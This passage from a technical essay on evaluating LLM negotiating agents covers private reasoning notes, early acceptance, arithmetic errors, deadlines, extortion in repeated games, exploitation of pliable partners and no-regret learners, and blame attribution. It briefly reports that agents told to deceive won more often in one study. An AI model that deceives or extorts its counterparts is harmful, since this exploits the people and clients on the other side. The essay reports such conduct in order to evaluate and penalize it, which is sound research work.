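An agent can't plan a trade if it doesn't know what the other side values. Before each message, AgenticPay's agents write private notes in which they estimate the other side's price limit, guess its tactics and choose a strategy. Removing these notes lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 30.9 to 27.4 in two-party tasks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. But the notes don't cover how much the other side cares about delivery, returns or the length of a lease, and the joint surplus comes from trades on those terms.

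Under the instructions, agents must also keep their preferences confidential. This makes trading harder, and private information can make some losses unavoidable. But an agent can learn about its partner's priorities without revealing exact values. For example, Team 1 could offer Team 2 a choice between an even split and a deal that gives Team 1 five eighths of the computing time and no space. Both are worth 5 to Team 1. Team 2 gets 5 from the first and 8.75 from the second, so its choice reveals which resource it values more.

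An evaluator can search the transcripts for such offers and for direct questions about priorities. An agent that made no such offers and asked no such questions had little chance of finding the trade except by luck.

#### Agreeing too early

The first acceptable offer may be far from the Pareto frontier. If Team 1 proposes an even split and Team 2 accepts immediately, they never discover that trading would give each of them another 3. In AgenticPay, the two models with the lowest scores also finished fastest, after 3.2 rounds on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the most rounds and scored slightly below GPT-5.4, so longer negotiations don't guarantee better deals.

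Some agents accept deals that are worse for them than their outside option. In *PieArena*, 5% of ERNIE 4.5's agreements and 2.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were of this kind, while several stronger models never made this mistake. These mistakes resemble the attraction to agreement that psychologists found in people.

Evaluators can test for early acceptance by letting the pair keep negotiating after it has agreed, with the existing deal as the fallback so that neither side risks losing what it has. If the pair moves from (5, 5) to (8, 8) in this second stage, it was able to find the trade but had stopped looking too soon.

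#### Arithmetic errors

A negotiator that miscalculates its own payoff may reject a good trade or propose a bad one. Zhu and colleagues measured how accurately models calculated payoffs that combined several terms. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0% and GPT-4.1 5.4%. These figures are consistent with the models' results in the job-offer case.

Other models don't fit the pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was right 95.8% of the time but realized only 78.0% of the surplus in that case, while Grok 3 was right 15.3% of the time and realized 85.4%. So accurate arithmetic doesn't ensure that an agent will look for trades, and an agent can sometimes find good ones with only a rough sense of its priorities. The comparison is imperfect because the accuracy figures come from negotiations between different models in other scenarios.

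Scaffolding can make an agent's arithmetic worse. In multi-issue scenarios, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the model had to keep track of more text. A calculator that shows the agent its own payoff for each proposed contract would remove this problem without revealing anything about its partner.

#### Running out of time

Most tests limit the number of messages, but real negotiations often have a time limit. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested time limits with LLM agents playing a hiring manager and a job candidate. Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and every message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents learned the total time at the start, and in one of the two conditions they also saw the time remaining at every turn.

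GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations without the time display and in 32% with it. With a limit of five to nine messages, it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The pairs that failed without the display had enough turns to agree, since they exchanged 6.7 messages on average and pairs limited to six messages agreed 98% of the time.

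Showing the agents a countdown hardly changed what they offered. The joint payoff from first offers was 20,088 points without it and 20,046 with it. But the odds that an agent accepted an offer were more than six times as high with the countdown, after accounting for the deadline and the payoff. The agents were therefore already making offers that their partners would accept under time pressure, but they didn't act on that pressure unless reminded of it. A message telling them to act with urgency worked even better.

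The effects of other remedies depended on the model. Instructing agents to estimate the remaining time raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, higher than the 23.7% it achieved with a countdown in the same batch. The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 16.3% to 14.3%.

A clock can also reverse the ranking of models. GPT-5 realized the most surplus in *PieArena*'s job-offer case, where only the number of rounds was limited. But it reached a deal in only 1% of timed negotiations without the display and 3.3% with it. Its long reasoning left time for only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models in the job-offer case, reached a deal in 44.7% of timed negotiations without the display and 72.0% with it. An evaluator who wants to measure trading skill should remove the clock. If the agent will face deadlines in use, the evaluator should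 also report a separate timed score.

### Lack of skill or unwillingness

An evaluator can't tell from a deal of (5, 5) whether the teams failed to find (8, 8) or one of them refused it. To find out, the evaluator can rerun the same negotiation, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Show both agents all the payoffs | They didn't know each other's preferences |
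| Calculate each agent's own payoff for every offer | They made arithmetic errors |
| Replace the clock with a limit on messages | They mismanaged the time |
| Let them improve a deal after signing it | They agreed too early |
| Tell both to maximize the total payoff | They had the skill but pursued other aims |

If a pair does much better after one of the first four changes, unwillingness is an unlikely explanation for its earlier result, because the agents' goals stayed the same. The evaluator should also test the changes in combination, because agents can have several problems at once. For example, an agent that can't calculate its own payoff may gain little from seeing its partner's.

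If the last change, instructing both agents to maximize the total, raises a pair from 62.5% to nearly 100% of the maximum surplus, the pair already had the necessary skill. The agents may have been unwilling to use it, or may not have thought to look for trades before the instruction. If the pair does no better, it may lack the skill or be ignoring the instruction.

A more direct test is to offer the agent a specific improvement. After the teams agree on (5, 5), the evaluator offers to replace the deal with (8, 8), and explains that the offer is final and that refusing it keeps the old deal. An agent that accepts was willing to make the trade but hadn't found it. If the agent correctly states that it would get 8 instead of 5 and still refuses, lack of skill is no longer a good explanation.

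The evaluator can then vary how the improvement divides the gains. Giving Team 1 11/16 of the computing time and no space produces payoffs of (5.5, 8.6), so Team 1 gains 0.5 and Team 2 gains about 3.6. If Team 1 accepts (8, 8) but refuses (5.5, 8.6), it objects to the division, not to joint gains in general. If it refuses both, it may care about beating its partner, distrust the evaluator's offer or be following an instruction that rules out the trade. The evaluator should check the agent's instructions before attributing the refusal to the model.

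An aggressive style is weaker evidence of unwillingness. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. A language model then rated each prompt for dominance and warmth. Agents with more dominant prompts tended to claim more value for themselves, but dominance had no significant effect on whether the agents reached a deal or how much joint value they created. Warmth was an important factor in success. These are associations, so they don't show that making a prompt warmer would lead to better deals.

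The evidence from language models mostly points to limited skill and poor use of time as the causes of unrealized gains, but it doesn't rule out unwillingness. *PieArena*'s scaffolding improved the deals of several weaker models while their payoffs stayed the same, which suggests those models had trouble inferring preferences or planning. But the scaffolding also gave the agents goals for each round, so it may have changed what they were trying to do. In the timed negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning disabled never reached a deal, with or without the time display. Sehgal and colleagues point out that such a result can't distinguish poor timekeeping from poor negotiating. An evaluator can tell which difficulty makes an agent fail only if the agent can succeed under favourable conditions.

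## Detecting agents that take the surplus from pliable partners

An efficiency score shows how much of the surplus a pair realized, but not why a partner accepted its share. If the test partners accept very little, the greediest agent can get the highest score.

### The demand game

In a game that John Nash introduced, two players each demand a share of a surplus without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100% or less, both players get what they asked for and nobody gets the remainder. Otherwise, both get nothing. The efficiency score is the fraction of the surplus that the players receive in total.

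Suppose every partner in the test asks for 20%. An agent that demands 80% then scores 1.0, one that demands 50% scores 0.7, and one that demands 20% scores 0.4. If half of the partners ask for 50% instead, the agent that demands 80% gets nothing from them, and the ranking changes. The last two columns of the table also refer to this mixed group.

| Agent's demand | Score, all partners ask for 20% | Score, half ask for 50% | Agent's average payoff | Partners' average payoff |
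|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 80% from pliable partners, 50% from firm ones | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Among the three agents with fixed demands, the one that demands 80% has the best score as long as fewer than 23% of partners are firm. When that share is between 23% and 37.5%, its high demand lowers efficiency, but it still earns more than the agent that demands 50%.

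The agent in the last row can tell pliable partners from firm ones, perhaps from earlier messages, so adding firm partners doesn't lower its score. Adding them exposes only agents that make the same large demand of everyone. An evaluator therefore also has to look at how the surplus is divided.

A demand of 80% deserves its high score if the partner will ask for 20% regardless. Raising the agent's demand from 50% to 80% is then a Pareto improvement, because the partner still gets 20% and the agent gets the 30% that would otherwise go unclaimed. But in most negotiations, a partner that would settle for 20% could also receive 50%. A test can allow for this by having the agent propose a complete division, which the partner accepts if its share is large enough. Agents that keep 80%, 50% or 20% then all score 1.0 with a pliable partner, and only the division distinguishes them.

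### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that simple strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce an unfair share of the rewards, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

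An extortion strategy with factor χ forces the players' long-run average payoffs to satisfy

*s*₁ − 1 = χ(*s*₂ − 1),

where *s*₁ is the extortioner's average and *s*₂ is its partner's. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does. The partner can't change this ratio, whatever it does and however much of the past it remembers.

The extortioner itself only needs to remember the previous round. One strategy with a factor of 3 works as follows:

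| Previous round | Extortioner's gain minus 3 times its partner's gain | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the probability that the extortioner cooperates in the next round. It equals the extortioner's previous action, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the number in the middle column divided by 26. Over a long game, the added amounts must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The numbers in the middle column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's.

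The partner earns the most by always cooperating. When it does, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11, so the partner averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or 1.91. The extortioner averages 21/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or 3.73.

This pair of payoffs lies on the Pareto frontier. Every round ends at either (3, 3) or (5, 0), and the line between those points, 3*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ = 15, is the part of the frontier that favours the extortioner. Substituting the averages gives 123/11 + 42/11 = 15.

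The pair therefore satisfies the outcome version of the criterion. A security condition doesn't detect the extortion either, because the partner gets more than the 1 it could guarantee itself. The pair also achieves 91% of the maximum joint surplus, measured from mutual defection. The unfairness shows only in how the gains are divided, with the extortioner taking three quarters of them.

A partner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff may end up yielding completely to an extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated such partners against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the partner's small improvements led it to the extortioner's best outcome, where the extortioner averaged 3.94 and the partner 1.59. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

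### Extortioners, copies and people who refuse

Extortion fails against a partner that insists on equal terms. Tit-for-tat forces both players to have the same long-run average payoff, so an extortion factor of 3 can hold only if both get 1. Two extortioners also end up at (1, 1), because each can gain three times as much as the other only if both gain nothing. Once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again.

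| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner with factor 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Always defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

All three agents reach an efficient outcome with the partner that always cooperates, so only the other two columns distinguish them. These results fit earlier research, reviewed in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, that found extortion strategies don't take over evolving populations.

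A partner that recognizes extortion can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. With a factor of 3, complete refusal lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Refusal can benefit the partner if the extortioner notices and lowers its factor, but it is futile against a fixed program. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues that "unbending" strategies, which don't give in to extortion, can foster fairness and cooperation. Tit-for-tat shows how this could work, since an extortioner facing it can get more than 1 a round only by lowering its factor to 1.

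People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments that paired people with extortionate or generous computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a program, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortioners eventually averaged more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. People may see little point in punishing a program that won't change its behaviour, which would make artificial extortioners more successful than human ones.

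### How pliable are language models?

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a specialized Bayesian program in the same trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value for each other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players took turns proposing a total of nine trades. The researchers compared the group's total gain with the highest total possible without leaving anyone worse off.

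The Bayesian program estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted or rejected, and proposed the trades that maximized its own expected gain. The table gives results for the version with three colours.

| Players | Share of maximum surplus | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
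| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

People and GPT-4o realized similar shares of the surplus in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. GPT-4o made generous offers, which other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted, and it often gave away chips it could have used for a better trade later.

The Bayesian program did best by making aggressive proposals, many of which failed. It also accepted any offer with a gain, however small, so each greedy proposer faced partners that would settle for very little. As in the demand game, greed and pliability together can produce a high efficiency score. The researchers never mixed the types of player, so the result doesn't show that the program would do as well with people, who might reject its offers. Both language models are also old.

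A more recent study suggests that language models still accept offers readily. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player conquest game based on the board game Risk. Each player has a secret objective, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their agreements. The study compared 82 games in which one person played against three language-model agents with agent-only games from the same starting positions.

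Agents from six models accepted deals without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 79.8% of deals this way, clearly more than people did. Agents also promised to send troops to an opponent about six times as often per deal as people did.

Accepting offers readily isn't always a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games and people won 41.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A first offer may be good enough to accept, so an evaluator needs to know what the deal was worth as well as how quickly the agent agreed.

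Changing the agents' instructions gave more direct evidence of pliability. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to bargain more aggressively, it accepted fewer offers outright but still closed about 95% of its deals, so the other agents rarely let a deal fail over its demands. Its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Because only one player can win, these win rates measure competitive success, not joint gains.

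### What an opponent can extract from a learning algorithm

Agents that learn from their payoffs can be pliable in a more predictable way. Many standard learning algorithms have little regret compared with the best single action. Most of them are also *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. An opponent who knows this can steer the learner by changing its own behaviour over time.

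*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives an example. The table below lists the opponent's payoff first and uses 0.01 in place of one very small payoff in the original game.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent: Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Opponent: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent commits to one strategy, possibly a random mixture of its actions, and the learner responds as well as it can, the opponent can average no more than 0. It does better against a mean-based learner by playing Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and then Bottom for the rest:

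1. During the first 500 rounds, Left builds up a total of 5, Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −500. The learner plays Left.
2. After the switch, Left loses 1 a round and soon falls below Right, so the learner moves to Right. The opponent now gets 2 a round.
3. Middle gains 1 a round but doesn't catch up with Right until the game ends.

The opponent averages about 1 a round and the learner about 0. The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned noticeably more over the whole game. But it could have averaged about 0.5 by playing Left at first and Middle after the switch. The learner fails a stronger standard, *no swap regret*, which requires that it could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first, such as Right with Middle. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't profit from steering a learner that meets this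 standard.

Steering provably doesn't pay in constant-sum games or when the learner has only two actions. The prisoner's dilemma gives each player only two actions, so it can't reveal this weakness, and a test needs games in which the learner has at least three.

Auctions show how steering can raise an efficiency score. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes each round. If the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, the seller can collect almost the item's full expected value by giving the item away at first to attract high bids, then charging high prices towards the end. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers.

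Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the item costs the seller nothing. The seller's best fixed price is 0.5. At that price, the seller earns 0.25 a round on average, the buyer gains 0.125, and the pair realizes 75% of the available surplus of 0.5. A seller that steers the buyer can earn almost 0.5 a round, but only by selling the item in nearly every round where the buyer's value isn't close to zero. The efficiency score then rises to nearly 100%, while the buyer's gain falls to almost nothing.

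Braverman and colleagues also describe a learning algorithm against which the seller can earn no more than it would by charging the fixed price. A buyer that uses it keeps its 0.125, but the efficiency score returns to 75%. An evaluator who looked only at efficiency would prefer the buyer that the seller can exploit.

This concern is also practical, since Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing are largely consistent with no-regret learning. But an algorithm that an opponent can steer isn't always a bad choice, and the learner's own payoff shows whether it is. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) points to contracts between a principal and an agent where both sides benefit from such an algorithm.

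*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP), no fast method always comes close to the best plan for steering a learner in general-sum games. A learner can still lose to simple plans, such as switching from Top to Bottom halfway through, but an evaluator usually can't calculate the most it could lose. Its losses to scripted opponents are therefore only a lower bound on its worst possible loss.

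### Designing the test

A test needs partners that differ in how firmly they bargain. In a negotiation, three scripted partners could accept any deal that gives them at least 20%, 35% and 50% of the surplus, respectively. In a repeated game, one partner could always cooperate, another could play tit-for-tat, and a third could refuse until the terms improve. The evaluator should also pair the agent with a copy of itself and with other models, as *PieArena* does.

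For each type of partner, the report should give the deal rate, the efficiency score including failed deals, and how the gains were divided. It should also show how much the same partner gains with a reference agent, such as one that always proposes an even split.

A single average across partners isn't enough, because the evaluator can change the ranking by changing the mix of partners. In the demand game, raising the share of firm partners from 20% to 25% moves the top rank from the agent that demands 80% to the one that demands 50%.

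Results against several partners can also reveal extortion in a repeated game. The extortioner with a factor of 3 averages 3.73 to its partner's 1.91 when the partner always cooperates, 2.56 to 1.52 when the partner cooperates at random half the time, and 1 to 1 against tit-for-tat. These pairs lie on a straight line along which the extortioner's payoff rises by 3 for every 1 that its partner gains. Tit-for-tat's results lie on a line with a slope of 1. A language model won't follow such a simple rule exactly, but a steep slope is a reason to examine its behavior more closely.

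The evaluator should also test the agent in the pliable partner's role. An agent that accepts every offer will reach an efficient deal with any partner that proposes one, but may get almost none of the surplus. The evaluator can make increasingly demanding offers and record the smallest share the agent accepts. For agents that learn, scripted opponents should change their behaviour partway through.

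Scoring rules can encourage the conduct that the test is meant to detect. For example, a leaderboard that rewards agents for outscoring their partners creates an incentive similar to the one described in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

### Agents that bargain for a client

An agent bargaining for a client is supposed to claim surplus for that client, so an uneven division is not necessarily a failure to cooperate. A person who hires an agent to buy a car doesn't want it to offer the dealer half of the savings, and a dealer who accepts a low price can usually look after its own interests. Unless the parties have adopted a fair-division benchmark, the evaluator has no standard for judging that 80% of the surplus is too much.

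Even with this reply, the efficiency score doesn't measure the agent's cooperation. An agent that takes 80% from pliable partners gets a perfect score partly because they ask for so little. The reply also doesn't justify losing deals by demanding too much. When half of the partners are firm, an agent that always demands 80% earns its client 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would earn by demanding half. If both clients use this agent, they get nothing.

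An agent's duty to its client does not justify every way of claiming value. In *Cooperate to Compete*, telling an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, slightly more than telling it to bargain aggressively did. An evaluator can accept hard bargaining for a large share and still penalize lying to get one.

The pliable partner may also be acting for a client. If the partner is a language model that accepts poor offers because its training made it agreeable, its client bears the loss without having chosen to be generous. That client needs to know how much its agent gives up to demanding partners, even if those partners have done nothing wrong.

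## Dividing a pair's shortfall between its two agents

An efficiency score describes a pair, but a developer usually wants to evaluate one agent. Suppose Agent 1 always chooses Bach and Agent 2 always chooses Stravinsky. Each reaches an efficient outcome with a copy of itself, for a total payoff of 3. When paired with each other, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Either agent could have prevented the loss by switching, and neither convention is better, so the payoffs don't determine how much of the lost 3 each agent caused.

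Stastny and colleagues saw failures of this kind when they paired agents from separate training runs. Loftin and colleagues prove more generally that an outsider can't count on cooperating with the members of a population, even if they cooperate well with one another, unless it has some information about their conventions.

Several methods still assign each agent a share of the shortfall. Most divide a total, so both agents' payoffs must be in the same unit.

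### What one agent could have changed alone

The simplest method asks how much better the pair would have done if one agent had played as well as possible and the other had kept its policy. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this method and several others for teams that share a reward. If *J* is the team's expected return, the loss Δ is the highest attainable *J* minus the actual *J*. The part that agent *i* could have recovered alone is

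Δᵢ = max over π′ᵢ of *J*(π′ᵢ, πⱼ) − *J*(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two agents' actual policies.

In the stag hunt, two agents that both hunt hare have a total payoff of 4, while the best total is 8. If one of them switches to stag, the total falls to 3. Neither agent could have recovered anything alone, so the method assigns no blame to either, although the pair lost 4 units. In the concert example, each friend could have recovered all 3 lost units alone, so the method assigns 6 units of blame in total, twice what the pair lost.

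The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids both problems. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could improve. For two agents, agent *i*'s share is

½Δᵢ + ½(Δ − Δⱼ).

The first term covers the case where *i* improves first, and the second covers the case where *j* does. The two agents' shares always add up to Δ.

| Outcome | Loss in total payoff | Recoverable alone (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Shapley shares (Agent 1, Agent 2) |
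|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, different concerts | 3 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Stag hunt, both hunt hare | 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt, only Agent 2 hunts hare | 5 | 1, 5 | 0.5, 4.5 |

The last two rows illustrate a weakness that Triantafyllou and colleagues identify. If Agent 1 switches from stag to hare while Agent 2 hunts hare, the team's return rises from 3 to 4, but Agent 1's share of the blame rises from 0.5 to 2. Using blame as a training signal would therefore penalize an agent for improving the team's return. The higher blame is still defensible as a judgement about cooperation, because an agent that hunts stag leaves the best outcome open to its partner.

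A stricter method in the same paper never assigns a group more blame than the part of the shortfall that the group could have recovered by itself. This prevents excessive blame, but the method again assigns none when both agents hunt hare.

All these calculations require the agents' policies, which an evaluator can usually only estimate. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, a principle they base on the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An evaluator can apply this principle by calculating an agent's blame under every policy consistent with the data and reporting the lowest figure. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to uncertainty about the agents' policies.

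### Replacing each agent with a reference agent

Nobody can compute the best possible partner for a language model in a long negotiation. A practical alternative is to replace each agent with a reference agent and measure the scores. Suppose these are the efficiency scores:

| | Reference as Player 2 | Agent 2 as Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference as Player 1** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 as Player 1** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

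The actual pair scores 0.6 less than the two references. If we put Agent 1 in first, the score drops by 0.3, and putting in Agent 2 then lowers it by another 0.3. If we put Agent 2 in first, the score drops by 0.1, and putting in Agent 1 then lowers it by another 0.5. Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.4 of the shortfall to Agent 1 and 0.2 to Agent 2.

These averages depend on a choice about how to divide a shared loss. With a reference partner, Agent 1 loses 0.3 and Agent 2 loses 0.1, which together explain 0.4 of the pair's 0.6 loss. The other 0.2 appears only when the two agents are paired with each other, and the Shapley rule assigns half of it to each. The split is equal because the rule treats the agents symmetrically, so it isn't evidence about either of them. An evaluator should therefore report all three parts, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, before dividing the last one.

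The choice of reference also matters. The difference between the two agents' shares (0.4 − 0.2) always equals the difference between their scores with the reference (0.8 − 0.6), so the reference alone determines which agent looks worse. In the concert example, it can reverse the verdict:

| Reference agent | Agent 1 with reference | Reference with Agent 2 | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
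| Always chooses Bach | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always chooses Stravinsky | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Adapts to its partner | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each reference scores a total of 3 when paired with its own copy, so none of them is obviously unsuitable. The adaptive reference is the best of the three for diagnosis, because it shows that the whole loss comes from the combination of the two agents. But it would hide the fault of an agent that never adapts to anyone.

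### Pairing every agent with every other

Using many partners makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Psychologists who study groups of people have a model for such round-robin designs, David Kenny's social relations model. In a simple form, it is

*y*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ + noise,

where *y*ᵢⱼ is a measurement of agent *i* when it plays with *j*, such as its payoff, and *m* is the overall average. The actor effect *a*ᵢ is how much agent *i* tends to get from all partners. The partner effect *p*ⱼ is how much other agents tend to get when they play with *j*. The pair effect *g*ᵢⱼ is what remains for that particular combination.

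Both members of a pair have the same efficiency score, so separating actor effects from partner effects requires their individual payoffs. Suppose the extortioner with a factor of 3, an agent that always cooperates and an agent that plays tit-for-tat are each paired with the other two. The extortioner and the constant cooperator earn similar average payoffs, 2.36 and 2.45, but the extortioner's partners average 1.45 and the cooperator's partners average 3.36.

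Differences in convention appear as pair effects. Suppose two agents always choose Bach and two always choose Stravinsky. Each agent's pair total is 3 with one partner and 0 with the other two, so all four agents have the same average. The design therefore attributes every failure to the pairs rather than to individual agents.

This result depends on the population. If three agents choose Bach and one chooses Stravinsky, each Bach agent's pairs average 2 and the Stravinsky agent's pairs average 0. The Stravinsky agent now appears uncooperative only because its convention is rare. An agent's actor and partner effects therefore depend on which partners it is paired with, and the evaluator has to justify the choice of partners.

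### Measuring the partner's loss

Loftin and colleagues propose a measure called altruistic regret. It compares what the partner received with what it would have received in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for it:

Σₜ [*G*ⱼ(σ\*) − *G*ⱼ(*a*ₜ)],

where *G*ⱼ is the partner's payoff, σ\* is that equilibrium and *a*ₜ is the play in round *t*. "Pareto-optimal" has the same loose meaning here as in their definition of compatibility.

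Because the benchmark is the worst such equilibrium for the partner, an agent doesn't have to give its partner the most favourable division. In Bach or Stravinsky, each friend gets at least 1 in these equilibria but 0 if they go to different concerts, so both agents then have an altruistic regret of 1 a round. These figures measure the harm to each partner and don't divide the total loss of 3 between the agents.

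In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium gives each player 1. An agent that exploits a cooperator leaves its partner with 0, so its altruistic regret is 1. Altruistic regret can therefore detect exploitation, which an efficiency score can't. Like compatibility, however, it doesn't count mutual defection as a failure. An agent also scores better by giving in, since the exploited cooperator has an altruistic regret of −2.

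An agent can also score badly because of its partner's mistakes. Loftin and colleagues therefore assume that the partners have little regret and can cooperate with one another. They prove that, without the second assumption, there are some populations for which an agent could not learn to minimize altruistic regret from any amount of data. Before using the measure, an evaluator should test the partners on one another, because if they do badly, the evaluator can learn little about the agent from a high altruistic regret. The evaluator should also let the agent observe the partners' games so that it can learn their conventions.

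### Refused improvements and formal blame

A negotiation record sometimes contains more direct evidence. If one agent offers a change that benefits both and the other refuses, the evaluator can see who blocked the gain. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) likewise attributes responsibility for specific events in a sequence of decisions, whereas earlier work by Triantafyllou and colleagues attributes responsibility for a loss in average performance.

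Even a single event can have two causes. Suppose the two research teams have agreed on (5, 5), and a mediator offers to replace this with (8, 8) if both accept. Both refuse at the same time. Changing one team's answer would have made no difference, so if we test one decision at a time, we find neither team responsible.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a definition of causation in which a combination of events can be a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome but changing only some of them would not. In this case, the two refusals together are the cause, and each is part of it.

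Causing an outcome isn't the same as deserving blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame relative to what the agent believed before it acted. The blameworthiness of action *a*, compared with an alternative *a*′, is

[Pr(bad outcome | *a*) − Pr(bad outcome | *a*′)] × (*N* − *k*)/*N*.

The first factor counts as zero if it is negative. *k* is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or zero if it wouldn't have cost more. *N* is a number larger than any action's cost, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. An action's overall blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternatives.

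If Team 1 thought there was a 70% chance that Team 2 would accept the mediator's offer, its refusal raised the chance of staying at (5, 5) from 30% to 100%. Its blameworthiness is 0.7, because it would have given up nothing by accepting. If Team 1 was certain that Team 2 would refuse, its blameworthiness is 0.

The second factor helps explain why refusing a Pareto improvement is such clear evidence. In the five-agreement negotiation, moving from D, worth (4, 4), to A, worth (10, 2), raises the total but leaves Player 2 two units worse off. If we treat that loss as the cost and the lower total as the bad outcome, refusing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 when *N* is 10 and 0.5 when *N* is 4. By choosing *N*, the evaluator decides how much Player 2 should sacrifice. Accepting a Pareto improvement requires no sacrifice, so the blameworthiness of refusing one doesn't depend on *N*.

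Under the definition, a pair can also fail without either agent being to blame. If each friend was 80% sure that the other shared its convention, each chose the concert that made meeting most likely, so neither is to blame if they end up apart. Applying the definition to artificial agents requires evidence of what they believed, and an evaluator can provide some of it by stating the relevant probabilities in the instructions.

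An agent whose partner never proposes an improvement has nothing to refuse, so the evaluator should divide an agent's refusals by the number of improvements it was offered. Failing to propose a known improvement should also count against an agent, as it does under the move version of the criterion.

### What the Concordia contest can attribute

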